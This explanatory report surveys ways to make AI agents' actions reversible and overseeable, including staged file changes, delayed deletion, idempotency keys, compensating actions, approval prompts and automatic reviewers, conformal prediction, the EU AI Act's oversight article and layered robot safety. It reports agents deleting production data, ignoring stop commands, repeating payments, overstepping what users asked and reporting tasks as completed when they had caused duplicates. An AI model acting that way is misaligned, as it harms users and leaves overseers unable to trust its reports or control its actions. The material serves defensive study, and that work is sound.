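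Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code style checker also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage in eight tasks and went back to an earlier snapshot, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. Those changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

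No real users took part, so the study doesn't show how often a person would catch what the agent had accepted. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is much easier to spot in a list of three changes than in one of 3,000.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. This count excludes the review at the end of the session. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions per task without YoloFS.

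YoloFS covers only files. It can't hold back a change to a remote database or a cloud service, so it would not have staged the PocketOS deletion or a refund.

Many developers use Git to go back to earlier versions, but Git tracks only the files they have chosen, and it keeps its history in a folder that an agent can delete. Snapshots of a whole disk include everything, but restoring one also discards whatever the user has done since.

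YoloFS lets the agent decide when to roll back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool in which the agent only explains why it is stuck, and a separate reviewer decides whether to roll back and how far. If the agent has changed nothing since the last rollback, the tool rejects the request immediately, because rolling back would only produce the same state.

### Delayed deletion

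A cloud provider can make deletions reversible by delaying them. With a soft delete, the provider marks the item as deleted but erases the data later, so anyone who notices a mistaken deletion before then can restore the item.

Within days of the PocketOS accident, Railway began delaying volume deletions made through its API. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, these deletions now take effect after 48 hours, as deletions made in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab says Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

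The delay has two drawbacks. Someone has to store the deleted data for another 48 hours, and private data that should never have been on the server stays there during that time. A provider could offer immediate deletion for such data, but if the agent's token allowed immediate deletion too, the delay would no longer protect against the agent.

A 48-hour delay can also be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody needs it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data is gone. Alerting a person immediately would help, and costs less than a longer delay.

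The shop could delay its refunds in the same way and pay them all at the end of the day. Having a clerk check all 1,000 would cost $5,000, more than the $4,000 that the 20 wrong ones cost. But if a new model version began to confuse orders at nine in the morning and someone noticed at noon, the shop could cancel the morning's refunds before any money had moved. Customers would wait up to a day longer for their money.

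### Backups the agent cannot reach

A short delay doesn't help if nobody notices the damage for weeks, or if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it. In those cases the owner needs a backup that the agent can't damage. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one command deleted both the data and its ordinary backups, and the owners recovered the data only because the provider had another copy.

A developer can send backups to a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. The program that makes the backups should be able to add copies but not change or delete them, because the agent might find that program's token.

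The age of the newest backup determines how much data the owner can lose. With a nightly backup, the shop could lose the records of up to 1,000 refunds. Loading an old copy over the live database would also erase every correct change made since. Restoring the copy beside the live system and transferring only the missing records is usually safer. Someone should practise this before an accident, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

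### When a retry pays twice

It is hard to correct an action when nobody knows whether it happened. Suppose the refund agent chooses the right item this time, the $40 lamp:

1. The harness sends the refund request to the payment API.
2. The payment company sends the customer $40 and replies that the refund has succeeded.
3. The reply never arrives. After 30 seconds, the harness reports to the agent that the call timed out.
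4. The agent takes the timeout for a failure and calls the refund tool again.
5. The payment company treats the call as a new request and sends another $40.

The $50 cap on each order might not stop the second payment, because the shop's records may not include a refund whose confirmation never arrived. Some payment APIs reject a second refund for the same purchase, but email services usually don't block duplicate messages.

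AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers in *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* that it is fairly simple to make an action happen at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Making it happen exactly once is harder. For charging a card or sending a one-off text message, AWS suggests switching off retries so that the action happens at most once. The customer then never gets two refunds, but if the request is lost, she gets none until someone looks into it.

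An idempotency key removes this dilemma. It is a unique number or string that the caller attaches to a request, and the server carries out only one request for each key. If the harness sends the refund with key 7301 and gets no answer, it resends the request with the same key. If the payment company has already paid, it finds the key in its records and returns the original reply without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the refund goes through.

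Idempotency keys work only for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may discard a key after 24 hours in the first version of its payment API. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing service. An agent that resumes an interrupted task the next morning could therefore pay again even if it uses the original key.

Keys also fail if the model writes a new one for each attempt. If the first request has the key "refund-58231" and the second has "refund-58231-retry1", the server will treat them as two refunds and pay both.

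### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The test software deliberately produced timeouts and other faults, and ordinary code then counted how many times each action had taken effect. Because most runs contained a fault, the results below are not everyday failure rates.

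When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked up the result before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

Checking the result doesn't help if the first request is still pending. Suppose the lamp refund request times out after 30 seconds. The agent checks at 40 seconds, finds no refund and sends another request, and then the first one goes through at 90 seconds. In this situation, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take.

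Waiting before the check helps only if the wait is long enough. When requests could take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84% of runs. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them automatically, it did both in 94% of runs, with hardly any waiting.

Li also tested a setup in which every service accepted keys but the harness did not attach them. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 retries the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries led to a duplicate. The model wrote a new key for only two retries, and both caused duplicates.

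The harness should therefore create the key and attach it to the first attempt. It can compute the key from the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's ID, the type of action, the arguments and a time slot into the key. But a retry gets a different key if it falls in the next time slot, or if the model rewords an argument such as the "reason" field.

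*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids the rewording problem by computing the key only from fields the developer selects. For a refund, these could be the order number and the amount. But if a customer bought two identical lamps and both arrived broken, her second refund would look like a repeat of the first.

A safer harness saves the complete call with a random key before sending it, and resends the saved call on a retry. This also works with Stripe, which returns an error if a key it has already received arrives with different arguments. The harness still has to recognise when the model's second call is a retry, which is easier if each item in an order has its own number.

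Some software resends failed requests automatically before the agent sees an error. In Li's tests, automatic resending reduced the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates from 72% to 50%. Developers should switch it off for any action that changes something and has no key or similar protection against duplicates.

If a service accepts no keys, asking a person about an action's result can be safer than looking it up. When the strongest models had no way to look up a result, they usually asked a simulated operator, who always knew it. They duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with 28% or more of the unprotected actions whose results they could look up. The shop can't rely on the agent's report to find duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

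### Transactions over a whole task

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Databases have long offered transactions for their own records. If a shop's software marks an order as refunded and then fails to update the stock, the database can undo the first change.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does during a task. The agent's changes become final only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses the intermediate steps or compensates for them. Someone has to write those conditions, though, and it is easier to write a check that a program passes its tests than a check that a refund is for the item the customer complained about.

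*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back an agent's messages. It makes file changes in a separate copy, puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, writes a summary and prepares to post it in the team's chat. Each step looks reasonable alone, but Cordon records which results the message came from, so it can hold a message that might reveal the key.

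Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' tests before they did damage, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose the workflows and built the stand-ins themselves, so the difference may be smaller in practice. An outbox can't help when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as when it asks a customer which item is broken.

### Cancelling steps at other companies

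Software cannot simply undo a booking at another company, but it may be able to cancel it. A compensating action is a second action that reverses the effects of the first as far as possible. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. The customer has paid for part of a trip that the agent can't finish booking. RAC handles this as follows:

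1. The developer pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", and specifies where to find the confirmation number.
2. The harness logs every call and its result.
3. When a call fails, RAC first tries it again if the fault looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative.
4. If neither works, RAC cancels the completed steps, with the most recent first, and adds a summary to the agent's context.

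A model could plan the cancellations itself, but it would have to find the right confirmation numbers in a long conversation full of errors. *SagaLLM* (2025) makes this easier by storing each step's inputs and outputs and recording which steps depend on others. Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM still relies on a model to choose the compensating actions. They report that on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than model-based recovery in both speed and token use.

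RAC has a serious weakness of its own. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing, so it would ignore an email that had already been sent. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In the paper's travel example, the agent makes the reservations immediately because Atomix can cancel them later, but Atomix holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. If a step fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order. It reports anything it cannot reverse, such as a cancellation fee, to a person.

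The researchers tested Atomix on 30 tasks from τ-bench's simulated shop and made 30% of the tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leaving stray changes behind, while most of the alternatives completed no more than two. A method that restores a saved state and repeats the work did about as well as Atomix on these tasks, completing 16.

In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. This depends on the developer labelling email as irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues leave other software to check whether an action is the right one, so Atomix would release the email about the desk chair as soon as the mistaken refund had gone through.

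### What nobody can undo

Some actions can only be partly undone. A shop can follow a mistaken email with a correction, and a company can replace a leaked password. A machine can move its arm back to the starting position, but that doesn't repair whatever the arm hit.

Money can be returned after a payment settles if the customer or the payment company cooperates, but that doesn't erase the mistake. Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer had still paid twice.

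Agents don't seem to take more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear error, the agents in Li's tests repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers therefore have to label the irreversible actions themselves and make the harness hold them until the other steps have succeeded.

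## Deciding when a person must approve

A harness that holds back an irreversible action can also ask a person to approve it. A person can catch errors that no rule anticipates, such as a refund for a chair when the customer wrote about a lamp. But people have limited attention, and they can't catch errors in requests they approve without reading. A developer therefore has to decide which actions to ask about and when.

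### Four ways to involve a person

| | What the person sees | Time to decide | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | No limit, since nothing has happened yet | Details the agent settles later, and departures from the plan |
| Approving single calls | One call and its arguments | No limit, but the agent waits and the person has to stop other work | Effects that the call's text doesn't show, and harm that several calls cause together |
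| Reviewing staged results | The finished changes | No limit until someone needs the result | One bad change in a long list, and anything the harness couldn't hold back |
| Watching and interrupting | Each action as it happens | Often only seconds | Any action that finishes before the person reacts |

A plan lets someone correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm, but the plan may leave out the fact that person needs to know. Alexey Grigorev, for example, let "terraform destroy" run without seeing a list of what it would delete.

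Asking a person to approve single calls suits actions whose effect fits in one line, such as "Refund $180.00 for one desk chair". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a yes-or-no confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change the call's arguments. With the second option, a clerk at the shop could replace the chair's order number with the lamp's, so the agent would not have to guess again.

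A review of staged changes shows what the agent really did and needs only one interruption per task.

Watching is the weakest protection against a sudden mistake. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and Summer Yue saw her emails disappearing but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. It works better against harm that builds up slowly, such as a morning of refunds by a model version that confuses orders. (The next section covers emergency stops for machines.)

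### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

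Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject dangerous commands. During each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second model that Anthropic uses as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

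The exact figures are open to doubt. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the product that replaces manual approval. Part of the decline over a session could come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

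Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

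In 80 of the 290 accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a shell script with several commands, and one option stops Codex from ever asking about that editing command again.

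Software developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A tool that learns permissions from a user's past decisions may therefore record a tired user's clicks as trust. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

Anthropic lets its automatic reviewer decide most cases. The user must step in only after the reviewer has blocked three calls in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes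 to live systems themselves.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) versus 5% for new users.

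Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show that the interruptions prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. An agent that runs without approval prompts also gives its user more chances to interrupt, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave.

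On Anthropic's API, people were less involved in more complex tasks. 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If that is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 calls, few enough for a person to read properly. However, a language model classified the calls, and it had no information about what happened outside the conversation. The share of irreversible calls also varies widely between agents. Most of a coding agent's calls read or edit files, while the shop's agent moves money whenever it refunds a customer.

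### Errors that careful reviewers miss

Fewer approval prompts would reduce fatigue, but a rested person can still trust an agent too much. This tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence is called automation bias.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but still passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

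In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but their checks often could not reveal the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily show this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have noticed, because the total should have been zero.

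After the first three tasks, the participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors in the second half, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task's tests had failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the error. The second figure comes from only six people.

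Python programming skill helped participants find errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The shop should therefore choose reviewers who know its orders and policies, even if they have never used an agent.

People may still miss an agent's errors when given a better display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

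### Rules that people set in advance

People could also decide once, before the agent starts, instead of answering each prompt. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

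- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- People who saw only the actions that a language model had not already allowed blocked 53.9%.
- People who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked about 40%.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

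Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some people may also have been glad to get the $12 travel insurance that counted as overreach. The results still suggest that a developer should not treat an "ask" rule as a firm limit.

### A simulated user who never gets tired

Confirmation worked much better in ROGUE-AI, the system that rebuilds reported accidents. Wang and colleagues had a simulated user approve only the actions that the task had asked for. With this safeguard, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions, but fewer tasks got done. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation (26%) and 94 of 234 without any safeguard (40%).

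The simulated user doesn't represent a tired person well, because it applied the same rule to every request and never lost track of the task. If people had rejected the dangerous requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would have approved about 86% of those requests. The result shows that confirmation can stop these accidents when the reviewer compares each action with the task, but it doesn't show how often a real reviewer would make that comparison.

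Even a tireless reviewer who follows this rule could approve something harmful, because in many of the sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed, the task instructions included the harmful step. They tested several other safeguards with variants designed to get around them, but did not test confirmation this way.

### Reviewing 1,000 refunds or 50

The shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose a clerk takes 15 seconds to compare the preview of a refund with the customer's message. This check is less thorough than the full check that cost $5 in earlier sections. The catch rates and the quality of the first ranking in this example are invented.

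Reviewing every refund takes about 4.2 hours. If the clerk's attention wanders and he catches 60% of the errors, he stops 12 wrong refunds and lets 8 through.

Reviewing only the 50 riskiest refunds takes 12.5 minutes. If those 50 include 16 of the 20 wrong refunds, and the clerk catches 90% of them now that he is fresh, he stops 14.4 on average. He misses 1.6 and never sees the other 4, so 5.6 wrong refunds go through.

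The shorter review does better here only because the ranking is very good. The table shows what happens when it isn't.

| Refunds reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Wrong refunds that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 50 riskiest, very good ranking | 16 | 90% | 5.6 |
| 50 riskiest, mediocre ranking | about 4.7 | 90% | about 15.8 |
| 50 at random | 1 | 90% | 19.1 |

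To match the full review, the 50 refunds must contain at least 13.3 of the 20 errors. The mediocre ranking in the table has an AUROC of 0.75, which is the best that any agent's stated confidence achieved in Princeton University's tracker. The very good ranking would need an AUROC of about 0.97. (Both calculations assume that the risk scores of right and wrong refunds follow bell curves of equal width.)

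The shop should therefore not rank refunds by the agent's confidence alone. It can also use its own records. For example, the agent can confuse two orders only if the customer has more than one, and is more likely to if her message doesn't name the item.

The catch rates also matter. If the clerk could stay alert for 4.2 hours and catch 90% of the errors, only 2 would get through a full review. If he did as badly as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% in the first 50 refunds and 5% afterwards, neither review would help much, because about 19 errors would get through a full review and about 17 would get through with the very good ranking.

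*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer more than a certain number of cases makes the outcome less safe. These results come from calculations, not from experiments with people.

The clerk should also check some of the other 950 refunds at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the ranking stopped working. If 4 of those refunds are wrong each day, a clerk who checks 50 a day will find an error about every five days.

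Managers can also check the reviewer's record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue, moving people between tasks, and not letting people review output they would benefit from approving. If the clerk's rejections fall from 14 a day to 2 while complaints stay the same, he has probably stopped reading.

### Conformal prediction: asking when several actions are plausible

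A ranking doesn't determine how many cases a person should see. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this limit from past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*, which introduced a planner called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. KnowNo works as follows:

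1. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and the software adds the option "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration cases, in which a person has already marked the right action. For each case, the developer calculates a score:

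score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right action

With n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of ε, the cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The prediction set for a new case then contains every action a for which 1 − p(a) is at most q.

Suppose the shop has 99 past requests and tolerates an error rate of 5%. The cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every order that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For the customer with the broken lamp, the model might give 70% to the chair and 25% to the lamp. Both orders are in the set, so the agent asks her which item broke. An agent that took the most probable order would refund the chair.

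The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest.

The guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident. Such a model sometimes gives the right action a very low probability, which lowers the threshold and makes the agent ask a person more often. An agent that is poor at telling right actions from wrong ones will therefore ask about many requests that it would have handled correctly.

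The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, including those where the agent asks, so fewer than 95% of the actions it takes alone may be right. With ε at 5%, the right order could be missing from the set for 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests, more than the 20 refunds it gets wrong now. To reduce this to 2 a day, the shop would have to set ε to 0.2%. It would then need at least 499 calibration cases and would probably have to ask many more customers.

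KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks instead of single steps because errors build up over a long task. It scores each task by the step where the model gave the right action its lowest probability.

A calibrated rule for when the robot should ask a person is reliable only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A new model version, a holiday rush or a new range of products can break this assumption without warning. The robot's success also depends on the person answering correctly, so a tired person can undo the benefit.

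Later work has made the method more practical. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reduced unnecessary questions by having the model look up explanations of similar past decisions before it judged the options. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapted conformal prediction to models whose interfaces don't show probabilities, partly by counting how often each answer appears in repeated runs.

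*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes an older method that can help when conditions change. It adjusts the threshold after each case, depending on whether the set contained the right answer. This keeps the long-run error rate close to its target, but someone has to find out the right answer, and the shop won't hear about every wrong refund.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

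Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and the safety parts of machines. The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

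- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Some exceptions apply to police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organizations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

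These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

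In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that having a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer when it fails. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that its proposed oversight works.

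Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 asks providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on system design and working conditions. An employer who gives a clerk 1,000 refunds to check can cause the bias however well the provider has explained it. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, because they act quickly across many systems and a small mistake can spread through later work.

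The critics are right that a reviewer's presence is weak evidence of safety. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a regulator could demand proof that reviewers catch errors. An organization can measure this by planting known errors among ordinary cases, with a safeguard that keeps them from taking effect, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

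## Connecting a model to robots and industrial equipment

A clerk can take 15 seconds to check a refund, but someone who sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague may have less than one second to react, so human oversight alone can't make a machine safe. Engineers already guard against control software failures by putting simpler, separate systems between the software and the motor. This also works for many of a language model's mistakes, but not all of them.

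### What changes when a tool call moves something

An injury can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored. Delay also matters more with machines than with software. If a call to a hosted model takes two seconds, a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels two metres in that time. A controller inside the machine that reacts within 10 milliseconds would engage the brakes before the arm had moved more than one centimetre.

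The agent's information is also less exact. The shop's database returns an exact order number, but a camera returns an image that the model has to interpret. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot unsafe robot actions in homes, warns that a small perception error or a slight deviation from the planned path can injure someone or cause severe damage.

Finally, doing nothing is not always safe. If the refund agent stops halfway through a task, a customer has to wait. But suppose an agent opens a valve to fill an empty 1,000-litre tank at 200 litres a minute, then loses its internet connection. The tank starts to overflow after five minutes, although the model made no mistake. The same could happen if a safety filter blocked the model's next answer. A developer can prevent this by giving commands an expiry time, so that the tool offers "open the valve for 60 seconds" instead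 of "open the valve".

### Choosing the steps or controlling the motion

In many advanced robots, a language model plans each step of a task and other software controls the motors. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement, which companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use. If the task is tidying a table, for example, the language model might decide that the next step is to pick up the cup. A second model, called a vision-language-action model, works out the joint angles and gripper positions for that step, and other software converts these into motor commands.

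The two models make different mistakes. The planner may choose the wrong cup, while the motion model may reach for the right one and knock it over. The planner can take a few seconds to answer if the robot can safely wait, but the motion model has to keep up with the moving arm. Companies also give up some of the planner's reasoning ability to make it faster. Figure's planner had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

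A developer can limit the mistakes a language model can make when planning a robot's actions by letting it choose only named steps, or destinations on a map that ordinary navigation software then drives the robot to. A tool that accepts raw motor speeds is like a command shell, because it lets the model attempt any movement the motors can make.

### Three layers between the model and the motor

Suppose the online shop installs a robot arm in its warehouse. The arm takes items from the shelves and puts them on a table, where an employee packs them. A typical layered design works like this:

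1. The language model proposes a movement by returning a tool call.
2. A deterministic controller, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, compares the call with fixed limits on speed, force and position. It also checks the interlocks, which are conditions that must hold before the machine may move, such as a closed gate. If the call passes, the controller runs the motors and keeps checking the limits during the movement.
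3. An independent safety system monitors the machine and stops it if it becomes dangerous. It doesn't need to read the tool call.

*Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand, divides a safety system into sensors, a logic unit and the devices that act, such as brakes or valves. Rausand counts a protective layer as independent only if no single cause could disable both it and another layer. If the controller and the safety system shared a camera, for example, a dirty lens could blind both.

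Separate equipment isn't always enough. Part 7 of the international safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) points out that even two different programs can fail together if their programmers worked from the same faulty specification.

Safeguards protect much better when they fail independently. In an invented example, the model proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 commands, the controller misses one in 100 of those, and the safety system fails to stop one in 1,000 of the movements that reach it. If these failures are independent, one command in 100 million leads to a dangerous movement that nothing stops. At 1,000 commands a day, that happens on average about once every 274 years. If the safety system fails whenever the controller does, it happens on average once every 100 days.

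### One command, with two mistakes

The customer with the cracked lamp now asks for a replacement instead of a refund. The warehouse has a new lamp on one shelf and, on another, a returned lamp with a damaged cable. The model returns this call:

```
{"name": "move_item",
 "arguments": {"item_id": "LAMP-0417",
               "to": "packing_table",
               "speed_m_per_s": 1.5}}
```

The first mistake is the speed, which is too high because an employee is standing at the packing table and the shop limits movements near a person to 0.25 metres per second. The controller rejects the call and returns the limit to the model, which resends the call with a speed of 0.25.

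If a bug in the controller let the arm move at 1.5 metres per second anyway, the safety system could still stop it. Its own scanner would detect a person near the fast-moving arm, and its logic unit would cut power to the motors and apply the brakes.

The second mistake is the choice of item, because LAMP-0417 is the returned lamp. The arm lifts it gently, carries it at the permitted speed and sets it down in the right place, so no layer stops the movement. Unless the employee notices the damaged cable, the customer receives a lamp that could give her an electric shock.

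A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can find such gaps before the arm is in use. In this method, which IEC describes, a team goes through a design with a list of guide words and asks what each would mean at every point. For the arm, the results might include:

| Guide word | Possible failure | What stops it or limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| More of | The arm moves too fast | The controller's speed limit, then the safety system |
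| Less of | The grip is too weak and the lamp slips | The controller's minimum force for that item |
| None | The model's next command never arrives | The controller holds the arm still |
| Part of | The arm loses power while holding the lamp | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| As well as | The arm drags a second box along | The controller's force limit |
| Other than | The arm moves the returned lamp | Nothing |

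The method comes from the process industry, and IEC warns that it is hard to apply to software without changes.

The layers check how the arm moves, but they can't detect that it has picked the wrong lamp unless the shop supplies information about which one the customer should get. The arm could scan each item's barcode, and the controller could reject anything not listed as fit for sale. Keeping returned goods out of the arm's reach would be simpler. A planner like KnowNo could also ask an employee which lamp to take, if both lamps were in its prediction set.

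### Emergency stops and safe states

Summer Yue's commands from her phone failed to stop her email agent. A stop button that only sends a message to the agent could fail in the same way. A machine's stop button should bypass both the model and the harness, for example by cutting the power and applying the brakes. The machine should then stay off until a person resets it, because otherwise the model's next call could start it again.

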